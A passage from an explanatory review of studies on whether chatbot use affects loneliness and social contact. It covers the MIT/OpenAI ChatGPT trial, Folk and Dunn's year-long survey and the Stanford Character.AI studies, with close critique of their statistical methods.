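It may also matter that participants chatted because a researcher asked them to. In Li's trial and in Guingrich and Graziano's, most of the people given a chatbot stopped using it when the study ended, which suggests that they got little they wanted from it. Someone who downloads Replika after a divorce and uses it every night might get more relief than these people did, or might spend three hours a night on it, with effects that a trial of ten minutes a day can't detect.

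In a five-week trial that Guingrich and Graziano describe, Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. Those with the daily task grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to enjoy other people's company more. These results are mildly reassuring about moderate use. The comparison group's use of AI also shows how hard it has become to find a control group that doesn't use chatbots.

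A human partner can also become a friend. About a third of the pairs in Li's trial exchanged contact details, and some moved their conversations to Instagram. As new students at the same university, partners could also meet for lunch and introduce each other to people they knew. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from gaining a friend, or the prospect of one, rather than from the texting itself. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment had no such prospect, because their human partners were anonymous online workers.

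Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to know. A researcher testing whether human words comfort people more than a chatbot's should pair strangers who can never meet, perhaps students in different countries. A university deciding how to help its new students has no reason to remove the possibility of friendship, because that is a large part of what it would be offering them.

### No better than a journal

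Sam worked no better than a journal in Li's trial, but the trial gives no evidence that the chatbot hurt anyone. The students who talked to Sam became very slightly less lonely, and they felt better after their chats. To show harm, a trial would have to find that chatbot users ended up lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Li's trial had no group that did nothing, so Sam and the journal may both have helped a little, to about the same degree.

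These trials also do not prove that chatbots are harmless. The margin of error in Guingrich and Graziano's results includes both a small increase and a small decrease in loneliness, and three weeks may be too short for either change to develop.

Displacement is a separate risk, and its harm depends on what people would have done instead. A student who chats with Sam rather than texting a classmate probably loses most of the benefit of that contact, while one who would otherwise have played word games loses very little. Guingrich and Graziano's results can't show which is more common, because their social health scale measured how people felt about their friendships but not how often they saw their friends.

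## The four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI

The trials described so far compared a chatbot with something else, such as a journal or a fellow student. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger trial that compared different versions of the same chatbot. In it, 981 adults used ChatGPT for 28 days and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less social. This is the study's best-known finding, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone an amount of use. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups showed very little.

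### Three modes and three kinds of conversation

The team recruited people through CloudResearch, a website for finding study participants, and paid them $100 for completing the month. Everyone received a new ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes: text only, an "engaging" voice, or a "neutral" voice. The voice groups used Advanced Voice Mode, in which ChatGPT listens and answers aloud, but they could also type. Different written instructions to the model made the engaging version livelier than ordinary ChatGPT and the neutral version more distant and professional.

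The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of conversation. One group got a personal topic every day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory". Another got a non-personal topic, such as how to save money, and the third could talk about anything. Combining the three modes with the three kinds of conversation gave nine groups, which averaged 109 people at the end of the trial.

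The team measured four outcomes with questionnaires and averaged each person's answers.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Possible scores | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, eight items | 1 to 4 | Before the trial |
| Socialising with people | Lubben Social Network Scale, six items | 0 to 5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
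| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

The second outcome's name is slightly misleading because the Lubben scale counts relatives and friends, not hours spent with them. Someone who cancels three dinners in a month may therefore get the same score as before. Emotional dependence includes feelings such as intense longing and a loss of autonomy, and problematic use includes signs of addiction such as preoccupation and withdrawal. The researchers first measured these two outcomes after a week of daily chats, so they could not detect any change during that week.

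The researchers had recruited 2,539 people, so over 60% did not complete the study. The smallest of the nine groups still had 99 members, which suggests that dropout was not far higher for any one version of ChatGPT. But people who found the daily chats upsetting or pointless had a good reason to quit, and the results leave out those who did.

### Little difference between voice and text

Across all nine groups, people were less lonely after four weeks than before, but they also socialised less, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same eleven researchers. This looks like what the displacement hypothesis predicts, with people getting comfort from a chatbot and seeing less of their friends.

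The trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no group without a chatbot. Phang and colleagues list this, the trial's main limitation, among the things they would do differently. Loneliness can fall without a chatbot, as it did in De Freitas and colleagues' control group. Socialising may have dropped partly because some people joined after an unusually sociable few weeks and then returned to normal. Participants who started with high scores tended to decline and those with low scores to improve, though the correlation was weak (−0.069). The French trial had a comparison group, and Osmonbekov reports that its chatbot users ended up lonelier.

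Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the versions of ChatGPT. In March 2025, the researchers reported that, after adjusting for time spent using ChatGPT, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and had less problematic use. These advantages shrank with heavier use. People who spent a lot of time with the neutral voice socialised less than text users and had more problematic use.

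People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they were also less dependent on ChatGPT and showed less problematic use. These differences faded among people who used ChatGPT for longer. Non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. Perhaps talking about a treasured memory makes people miss someone, while relying on ChatGPT for daily practical advice makes it harder to do without.

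However, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a revised version of the paper, that neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect, so there may be nothing to explain.

The first version already gave reason to expect this, because its two analyses of the data disagreed. A mixed model, which accounts for several answers coming from the same person, showed no significant effect of voice or topic. An ordinary regression did show effects, but it had 4,896 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of data points minus the number of quantities being estimated). With 981 participants, that is about five data points per person, apparently treated as though they came from five different people.

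Asking one person five times how lonely they are gives much less information than asking five people once. If each person's answers barely changed from week to week, the regression's margins of error would be less than half as wide as they should be, and chance differences could easily look significant. The mixed model's results are therefore more trustworthy.

Adjusting for time spent is also a problem because the assigned version may have affected how long people chatted. The group with the engaging voice and no set topic was the most common among the heaviest tenth of users. Suppose even slightly lonely people will chat for 20 minutes a day with an engaging voice, while only very lonely people will type for that long. Among people who chat for 20 minutes, the voice users will then be less lonely than the text users, so the adjustment would make the voice appear beneficial even if it had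 no effect on loneliness.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, reports that people who used voice for short periods tended to fare better, while those who used it for a long time each day tended to fare worse. This doesn't establish that keeping voice chats short would help, because the researchers did not assign anyone to brief or prolonged use. The people who talked to the neutral voice for longest may have differed from the others to begin with.

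With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison between voice and text has a margin of error of roughly ±0.15 standard deviations, and adjusting for people's starting scores should narrow it. Voice is therefore unlikely to have a large effect, at least over four weeks when most participants do little more than the required five minutes a day.

The trial was also a poor test of simulated empathy. In an automated analysis of the conversations, Phang and colleagues found that the engaging voice used more emotional language than the neutral one, but that the text version used more than either. It was not clear that participants responded with more emotion to the engaging voice than to the neutral one. A later UK trial varied the chatbot's warmth much more directly.

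Among people who started out with high dependence and problematic use, both fell more with the engaging voice than with text. This might mean an engaging voice suits people who are already attached to a chatbot. But the researchers examined many combinations of starting scores, modes and outcomes, so some would probably look significant by chance. The "starting" scores for dependence were also measured at the end of the first week.

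### People who used ChatGPT more

In the revised paper, people who used ChatGPT more still did worse on the four outcomes, whichever version they had. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so differences in use can account for about 5% of the variation in that change. The heaviest tenth of users had a significant drop in socialising and significant increases in dependence and problematic use.

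The link between use and loneliness is less certain than the links between use and the other outcomes. Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by time spent, and described a trend toward less socialising, more dependence and more problematic use as use increased. They did not list loneliness as part of that trend. The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper included a further analysis that adjusted for more differences between participants. In that analysis, the coefficient linking use and loneliness was 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01, which is not clearly different from zero.

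The link between heavier use and problematic use is hard to interpret for a different reason. The two measures partly describe the same behavior, because the problematic-use questionnaire covers preoccupation with ChatGPT and losing control over how much one uses it, and people who feel this way tend to use it a lot.

Even a strong correlation would not show that ChatGPT harmed heavy users, because they chose how long to spend with it. Loneliness could instead lead to heavier use and produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 people join the trial, all of them score 2.0 for loneliness, and ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. In the second week, 20 of them have a flatmate move away, and their loneliness rises to 2.5. Ten of the 20 start talking to ChatGPT for 15 minutes every evening because the flat is quiet. The other ten stick to five minutes, as do the remaining 80 people.

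At the end, the average loneliness score is 2.5 for the ten heavy users and 2.06 for the 90 light users. The heavy users have become lonelier during the trial, and they probably have fewer people to confide in than the light users. A researcher who sees only the questionnaires and usage records might conclude that an extra ten minutes of ChatGPT a day raises loneliness by 0.44 points. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not change this estimate, because everyone started with the same score.

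Some of the trial's data suggest that people's social lives affected how much they used ChatGPT. Those who socialised less before the trial used it more, although the correlation was only −0.09. That is too weak to explain the whole link between use and socialising, and Fang and colleagues still found that heavier users socialised less at the end after adjusting for socialising at the start. ChatGPT may have displaced some contact with people, but adjusting for starting scores cannot account for events during the month, as in the flatmate example.

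The same caution applies to the personal characteristics linked to worse results. In the revised paper, people who trusted ChatGPT more, or found it more attractive as company, were more dependent on it and used it in more problematic ways. According to the joint summary, people who became attached easily in relationships, or saw ChatGPT as a friend, were also more likely to experience negative effects. These traits might help identify who is at risk. But people may also come to see ChatGPT as a friend because they already depend on it, and then changing how they think of it would do little to protect them.

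Researchers have to randomly assign how much people use a chatbot to find out what heavier use does, as in a later trial that had some ChatGPT users stop for two weeks.

### How much emotional use OpenAI found on ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT outside the trial. They had a language model check more than 3 million conversations for 25 signs of emotional use. Five were broad themes, including loneliness, vulnerability and dependence. The other 20 were more specific, such as whether the user sought support or whether ChatGPT used a pet name like "honey". The system returned only the labels, so no person read the conversations.

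The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode because they expected spoken conversation to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Power users showed every sign of emotional use more often, and some signs, including pet names, more than twice as often.

Most power users rarely had emotional conversations. Among about 6,000 who mainly spoke English, the majority showed most signs of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if any. Each sign was concentrated in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed a given sign in over half of their conversations. An average across all users would barely change if these few people became much better or worse off.

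The team also followed the power users over three months. For most of those with enough days of data, the share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell, but for a small group it rose. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use generally makes people more emotionally involved. The team couldn't explain why a minority became more involved, because OpenAI had no information about events in their lives.

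In November 2024, 4,076 users answered a short survey on the ChatGPT website, 1,743 of them power users. Power users were slightly more likely than the others to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The team could compare survey answers with automated conversation labels for around 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support in their conversations. This suggests that the labels reflect real differences between users, even if they are wrong about individual conversations.

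The survey probably missed some of the users most relevant to the research, because it appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. Someone who talked to ChatGPT on a phone every evening but never opened the website would not have seen the survey, and people who did see it could ignore it.

Comparing the two studies shows that the way people choose to use ChatGPT can be a misleading guide to its effects. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But in the trial, which randomly assigned who used voice, there was no clear sign that voice made people emotional. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversation choose voice. If so, people may well choose how long to talk to ChatGPT for similar reasons.

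OpenAI had a part in both studies. Its employees analyzed the ChatGPT conversations, with MIT advising on the survey questions, and the two organizations designed, ran and analyzed the trial together. OpenAI has an obvious interest in finding that few of its customers are emotionally dependent on its product. It published the instructions for its automated labels, so others can reuse the method, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations because the researchers did not keep their content. However, the researchers registered the trial's main questions in advance, and the finding about heavy users is unflattering to OpenAI.

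OpenAI has since replaced the models used in both studies, so the results describe ChatGPT as it was around the end of 2024. A newer model with a different personality or better memory might attract either more or less emotional use.

OpenAI concludes that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare, while Kirk and colleagues found that a third of UK adults surveyed had used AI for company or support in the past year. These findings are compatible because OpenAI measured the share of conversations that were emotional, whereas Kirk and colleagues measured the share of people who had ever had one that year. Someone who asks ChatGPT 200 practical questions in a year and talks to it once about a dying parent would be counted in that third, although only one of her 201 conversations was emotional. A small share of users can also be a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users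 at the time, so if only one in a thousand relied on it heavily for emotional support, that would be more than 400,000 people.

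## A year-long survey of whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or follows from it

People who used ChatGPT more during the MIT and OpenAI trial ended the month lonelier, but loneliness may have led to the heavier use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Folk and Dunn (2026) tried to work out which comes first by surveying more than 2,000 adults over 12 months. People who became lonelier went on to use chatbots more for company. Folk and Dunn also found some evidence that people who used chatbots more went on to feel lonelier, but only on one of their two measures of loneliness.

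### The participants and the questions

Half of the 2,149 participants lived in the UK, 28% in the US, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Their average age was 40. In four surveys, spaced four months apart, they reported how often they had used chatbots over the previous four months for social purposes, such as asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship. They also rated how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt over that period and completed a broader measure of social connection.

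In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents reported some social use, a little below the third of UK adults who did in Kirk and colleagues' sample. The average frequency of social use did not change significantly during the year.

Much of the study's sample provides little information about change. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and another 466 completed three. The remaining 704, about a third, completed one or two, and a single survey can't show how someone changed. People who never talk to chatbots also provide little evidence about what happens when use goes up. If the 979 were typical of the whole sample, roughly 250 to 300 of them were using chatbots socially at any one time.

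The survey's question about chatbot use was also broad. Asking a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city may affect people differently from chatting with it for company. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to go through with it than those who used AI for something irrelevant. A man who rehearses such conversations every week and a man who spends every Friday night with a romantic persona could give the same answer about how often they use chatbots socially.

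### Comparing people with themselves

Chatbot use and loneliness could be correlated even if neither affected the other. For example, a shy person may be lonelier than most people and also prefer typing to talking, year after year. Folk and Dunn report increases rather than differences between people, and the natural way to study increases is to compare each person with their own usual level.

Researchers first use all the surveys to estimate each person's usual chatbot use and loneliness. They subtract these usual levels from each answer to find how far above or below normal the person was at the time. They then check whether people who used chatbots more than usual in one survey were lonelier than usual in the next, and whether people who were lonelier than usual went on to use chatbots more. They also account for bad spells that last from one survey to the next. This method is called a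 random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, and the "random intercept" is the person's usual level. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied it to older adults who go online.

In this invented example, Maya is shy and Tom is outgoing. Use is the number of days a month each chats with a bot, and loneliness is scored from 0 to 10.

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 | Own average |
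|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's use | 10 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Maya's loneliness | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Tom's use | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tom's loneliness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

On average, Maya uses a chatbot on ten more days a month than Tom and is four points lonelier. Her shyness could explain both differences, so we can learn little about chatbots by comparing the two.

Maya and Tom look identical, however, when each is compared with their own average. Each used a chatbot on four more days than usual at the third survey, and each was two points lonelier than usual at the fourth. Maya's shyness can't explain this, because she was just as shy at the first survey, and neither can anything else that stayed constant, such as her childhood or where she lives. The reverse explanation, that loneliness led to more chatbot use, doesn't fit either, because neither of them was lonelier than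 usual before their chatbot use went up.

But something else may have changed. Suppose Maya and Tom worked in the same office, which closed shortly after the second survey. At first they had more free time and spent some of it with a chatbot. By the fourth survey their old colleagues had stopped calling, and they were lonely. The numbers would be the same even if the chatbot had no effect on either of them.

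### Break-ups, moves and slower changes

Folk and Dunn asked about several events that might create a misleading link between chatbot use and loneliness, including moving, a break-up, a new steady relationship and becoming a parent. An event can do this only if it is related to both. Hedrih reports that major life events did not predict a later increase in chatbot use. People who had been through a break-up tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more, so break-ups probably don't explain the results.

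Other changes are harder to list. Depression can develop slowly, and friends can lose touch without deciding to. Chatbot use may also be an early sign of trouble, because the survey counted advice on life decisions as social use. If a woman spends the spring asking ChatGPT whether to leave her husband, her social use goes up. She may well be lonelier by the autumn whether she leaves or stays, and the advice need not be the cause.

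### Emotional isolation and social connection

The results differed between the two measures of loneliness.

| Measure | Did lonelier people later use chatbots more? | Did people who used chatbots more later feel lonelier? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse, because that link appeared with both measures. The abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she would expect any changes to be "relatively subtle".

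She thinks the measures gave different results because social connection is more stable. It is closer to a person's whole self-image, which some extra chatting is unlikely to change, while feelings of isolation come and go more easily. This is plausible, since chatbot use can't predict much change in a measure that hardly changes in a year. But social connection did change enough for drops in it to predict more chatbot use, so its stability may not be the whole explanation.

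The single question may also be misleading, because the answer can depend on how someone reads one phrase. A longer questionnaire averages out such quirks. A person who has spent months confiding in a chatbot may conclude that they must be emotionally isolated, and say so, without feeling any worse than before.

The two results may also differ less than they seem to. If heavier use raised isolation by 0.06 standard deviations and lowered connection by 0.04, each with a margin of error of 0.05 (these numbers are invented too), only the first result would be statistically significant. So the study doesn't show that chatbots do no harm to social connection.

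The survey doesn't show that chatbots damage social connection either, but some press coverage missed this. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported that people who used AI more tended to feel "more isolated and less socially connected". Folk and Dunn looked for a link between chatbot use and feeling less socially connected, and did not find one.

The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, which usually means that researchers did not commit in advance to a single test. With two measures and two directions, there were at least four tests. If none of the links were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a nearly one in five chance of at least one significant result. Three significant results out of four are hard to attribute to chance. But only one of them supports the claim that chatbot use makes people lonelier, and other researchers should test that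 claim again with a plan fixed in advance.

If both effects are real, loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, but not necessarily in a spiral. Suppose an extra point of loneliness adds a tenth of a point of chatbot use four months later, and an extra point of use adds a tenth of a point of loneliness four months after that. After eight months, the original extra point of loneliness would have added only another hundredth of a point. Average use also stayed steady over the year, which makes a rapid spiral less likely, at least for most people. Dunn considers the question open and urgent for severely lonely people. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else.

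Folk and Dunn suspect that easy but shallow conversations with chatbots displace better ones with people, although their two measures of loneliness cover only feelings. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Character.AI users for a year and did ask about time spent with people in person.

### Students in Denmark and China

*Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a one-time survey by Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt of 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools. Of these students, 234 (14.6%) said they had had a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month. But when the researchers analyzed the students' own descriptions, they found that most of these conversations were practical. Only 39 students, or 2.4% of the sample, had used a chatbot for social conversation or emotional support.

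Those 39 students were lonelier and felt less supported than those who used chatbots for practical purposes or not at all. They were more likely to start a conversation when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or wanted to confide in someone. Seeing the chatbot as a friend did not significantly predict use. Herbener thinks these students mainly use chatbots to cope with negative feelings.

This fits the finding that loneliness leads to chatbot use, but 39 students is a very small number, and Herbener warns that students with a particular interest in chatbots may have been more likely to take part. Five in six of the Danish students who reported friend-like conversations had meant something more practical. Some of the adults who reported social use in Folk and Dunn's study may have done the same, so fewer of them may have used chatbots for company than their answers suggest.

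*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) reports a more favorable result from China, based on 1,200 students who answered three surveys about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, by about 0.9 points on the eight-item loneliness scale for each standard deviation of perceived support. Perceived support at the first survey was not significantly linked to loneliness at the second. In both intervals, students who felt more supported also became more anxious about social situations, and this anxiety predicted more loneliness later.

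Both results could be right, because Hu measured how supported students felt, while Folk and Dunn measured how often people used chatbots, and someone can talk to a chatbot every night and get little from it. In Hu's study, the benefit was clearest among students who already had plenty of support from family and friends, and it was not significant among those with little.

Hu also tried to compare each student with themselves over time, but the calculation did not reach a stable solution. The published results come from an older model that can't cleanly separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. An optimistic student, for instance, may both find a chatbot's replies more comforting than others do and be less likely to grow lonely as exams approach.

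## Character.AI users: a survey, donated chats and a one-year follow-up

Folk and Dunn relied on people's own accounts of how they used chatbots. Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao at Stanford University led two linked studies of Character.AI users. In the first, some users also shared their chatbot conversations. The second is the one-year follow-up that covered time with other people.

For the first study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. About three quarters were 35 or younger, and 60% were in a relationship. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026.

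### What people said and what they typed

Only 11.8% of survey respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, rather than entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But when respondents described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in a few keywords, 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", including nearly half of those who had chosen a different main reason.

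Some of this gap exists because the question allowed only one answer. Someone who uses the app mostly for fun may also think of a character as a friend. Others may not want to admit they use a chatbot for company, or may never have thought of their chats that way. The donated chats provide a check that doesn't depend on users' memory or candor.

Participants could donate their chats for an extra $20, and 237 of them donated 4,664 sessions containing 464,687 messages. They exported the chats with a browser extension that let them remove anything sensitive first. A language model summarized each session in one or two sentences, and a second model, GPT-4o, sorted the summaries into the same four categories as the survey question. Each person's companionship score was the share of their sessions that GPT-4o put in the companionship category. Three people checked the models' work and agreed with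 97% of the summaries and 93% of the classifications.

By this measure, 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship conversation. (The paper also gives a figure of 47.8% for those whose main reason was something else. Both can't be right, because so few people chose companionship as their main reason.)

The method probably counts some fiction as companionship. Many people use Character.AI to act out stories, and a summary may not show whether the feelings in a conversation are the user's or a character's. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* gives examples of "emotional and social support", a theme the researchers found in 80.3% of sessions. In one example, the user wants the strength to carry on a legacy and cope with their role in an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy hero than someone seeking comfort about their own life. Human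 checkers can confirm what a session contained, but they can't tell from that what it meant to the user.

Donors had also used the app for longer than other users, were more willing to confide in chatbots and had lower well-being, but they used chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the two groups but could not adjust for the conversations that donors kept private.

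### Companionship and lower well-being

The well-being score is the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, for statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely" (scored in reverse). People whose main reason for using chatbots was companionship scored 0.48 points lower than others who used them just as intensively, with a margin of error from 0.25 to 0.70 points lower. Those who described their chatbot as a friend or partner scored 0.32 points lower. Among users who donated their chats, well-being was 0.27 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the share of their sessions that involved companionship.

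The agreement between these three results is the study's best evidence because the measures have different weaknesses. The survey question misses people who want several things from a chatbot, and the chat labels may include fiction. The differences are also large enough to matter. For comparison, single people in the same analysis scored 0.47 points lower than people with a partner.

However, the size of the difference depends on what the researchers adjusted for. The 0.48 figure is not adjusted for how many close friends and relatives people had. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this and left out intensity of use, the difference fell to 0.22 points and was barely significant. The result from the donated chats stayed at 0.27.

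The survey measured close ties with only the two Lubben questions about relatives and friends people could talk to about private matters. People with more close ties had much higher well-being, by about half a point for each standard deviation in close ties. They were also slightly less likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, by about three percentage points per standard deviation (coefficient −0.03, margin of error −0.05 to −0.01). The donated chats showed no such link.

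People with fewer close ties were also more willing to confide in chatbots (coefficient −0.10). Confiding, which psychologists call self-disclosure, usually builds closeness between people and goes with better well-being. But among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, those who confided more in them tended to have lower well-being.

The table shows the difference in well-being between these companionship users and everyone else, at three levels of intensity and of willingness to confide. The figures are calculated from the paper's coefficients. For example, the difference was −0.40 at average intensity and grew by 0.31 with each standard deviation of intensity, which gives −0.71 for heavy users, who are one standard deviation above average.

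| | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.71 |
| Willingness to confide | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

The two rows look alike but have different explanations. Among people who used chatbots mainly for reasons other than companionship, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Heavy and light companionship users had about the same well-being (0.30 minus 0.31 points per standard deviation). The gap between the two groups widened with intensity because heavier users in the first group were doing better.

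But companionship users who were more willing to confide did have lower well-being, by 0.30 points for each standard deviation of willingness. This is the more worrying result, although it comes from only about 130 people. Neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship.

The donated chats suggest one reason why confiding might be linked to low well-being. Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Someone in that position was probably unhappy before opening the app. Confiding may have made them feel worse, or it may have helped a little but still left them less happy than most people.

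The researchers questioned each person only once, so they couldn't know whether anyone's loneliness had changed. Stanford's own summary of the study, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, nevertheless reports that users with few offline ties "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots".

### Users who did well

For most of the sample, people who scored higher on the scale of chatbot use intensity tended to have higher well-being. But only one of the scale's seven questions is about how long people spend chatting each day. Another is whether they agree that "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", and people who are content with their lives may be more willing to say so. In the analysis that used the donated chats, heavier users did not have higher well-being.

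Some of the comments in the supplement describe plausible benefits. One person said they had become better at handling awkward social situations, and another used the characters to act out stories they would be too shy to try with other people. Such uses might well add to a social life. Other users described the characters taking the place of people, including one who no longer talked to their husband.

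It is less clear whether heavy use is worse for people with few close ties. Stanford reports that intense use among people with smaller social networks was associated with poor well-being, but the paper's coefficients show the opposite. Each standard deviation of intensity was associated with well-being 0.25 points higher for people with an average number of close ties, 0.36 points higher for those with few and 0.14 points higher for those with many. People with few ties had lower well-being overall, but the heavy users among them had higher well-being than the light users.

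Close ties made less difference to the well-being of heavy users, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The same pattern would appear if chatbots helped people with few friends the most. A single survey can't show whether either explanation is right.

### A year later

The follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions*, came out in September 2026. Its first survey had 1,182 participants. They probably include most of the people in the earlier study, because the researchers recruited both groups in the same way and the groups' average scores are almost identical. The second survey took place an average of 12 months later, and 439 people completed it.

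Heavy users tended to remain heavy. Someone whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average at the start was typically 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, and lighter users were more likely to stop. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217.

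Zhang and colleagues argue that different kinds of involvement reinforce each other, so someone who starts chatting for fun may come to want companionship. In their main analysis, more intensive use at the start predicted more companionship use later (a coefficient of 0.32), and companionship use predicted more intensive use. But the researchers had changed the companionship question between the two surveys, from a single choice to a rating. When they used people's own descriptions, collected the same way both times, the first coefficient fell to 0.20 and the second almost disappeared. The first also lost significance when they left out people who had quit, whose later use they had coded as zero. So the study shows that habits last, but it is weaker evidence that casual use turns into companionship.

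How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The coefficient was −0.03, with a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.06, after the researchers accounted for well-being at the start and chatbot use at the end. People who used chatbots more intensively at the end had slightly lower well-being than their earlier scores would predict (−0.08), whereas the first study found a positive link. One possible reason for the difference is that the follow-up accounts for people's earlier well-being. In the first study, people who were already cheerful and proud of their hobby could have made heavy use look beneficial.

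The researchers conclude that early use harms well-being by leading to continued use. They multiply the link between early and later intensity of use (0.42 in this analysis) by the link between later intensity and well-being (−0.08) to get an indirect effect of about −0.03. This assumes that later use lowered well-being, but the researchers measured both in the same survey.

### Time with other people

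The second survey also asked how much time people had spent with others in person on an average day in the past week. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15, depending on the measure of chatbot use). The results were similar for companionship use and self-disclosure. This pattern is consistent with chatbots displacing human contact.

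The size of the supposed effect is again the product of two coefficients. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people went with 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about −0.024 standard deviations, which the paper rounds to −0.02.

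That is a very small effect. Judging by the scores for individual questions, a standard deviation of well-being is about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, so 0.024 standard deviations is roughly 0.03 points. This is equivalent to one heavy user in five answering one point lower on one of the six well-being questions. The effect was statistically significant, but that means only that it is unlikely to be exactly zero. A few people could have almost stopped seeing their friends, even with an average effect this small.

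Time with people accounts for only about 30% of the link between more intense chatbot use and lower well-being, although the paper's abstract says that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" it. When the researchers took time with people into account, the link shrank from −0.08 to −0.06 and was no longer significant. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the share was closer to a sixth, and the rest of the link remained significant.

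Even this modest share may not be displacement. Zhang and colleagues assume that people first use chatbots more, then see less of other people, and then feel worse. But they measured all three at the same time, and the first survey did not ask about time with people, so they can't tell whether heavy users had cut down on seeing friends or had always seen less of them.

The order could easily be different. A nurse who moves to night shifts may see less of her friends, feel low, and start chatting with a character at four in the morning because everyone she knows is asleep. In that case, the chats would not have replaced time with other people.

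The researchers tried to address the timing problem with a simulation. They estimated each person's chatbot use between the two surveys by mixing their first and last answers in various proportions and adding random noise. Heavier use went with lower well-being in every version, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular way of measuring use. But the simulation adds no information about what happened during the year, so it can't establish whether heavier use or lower well-being came first.

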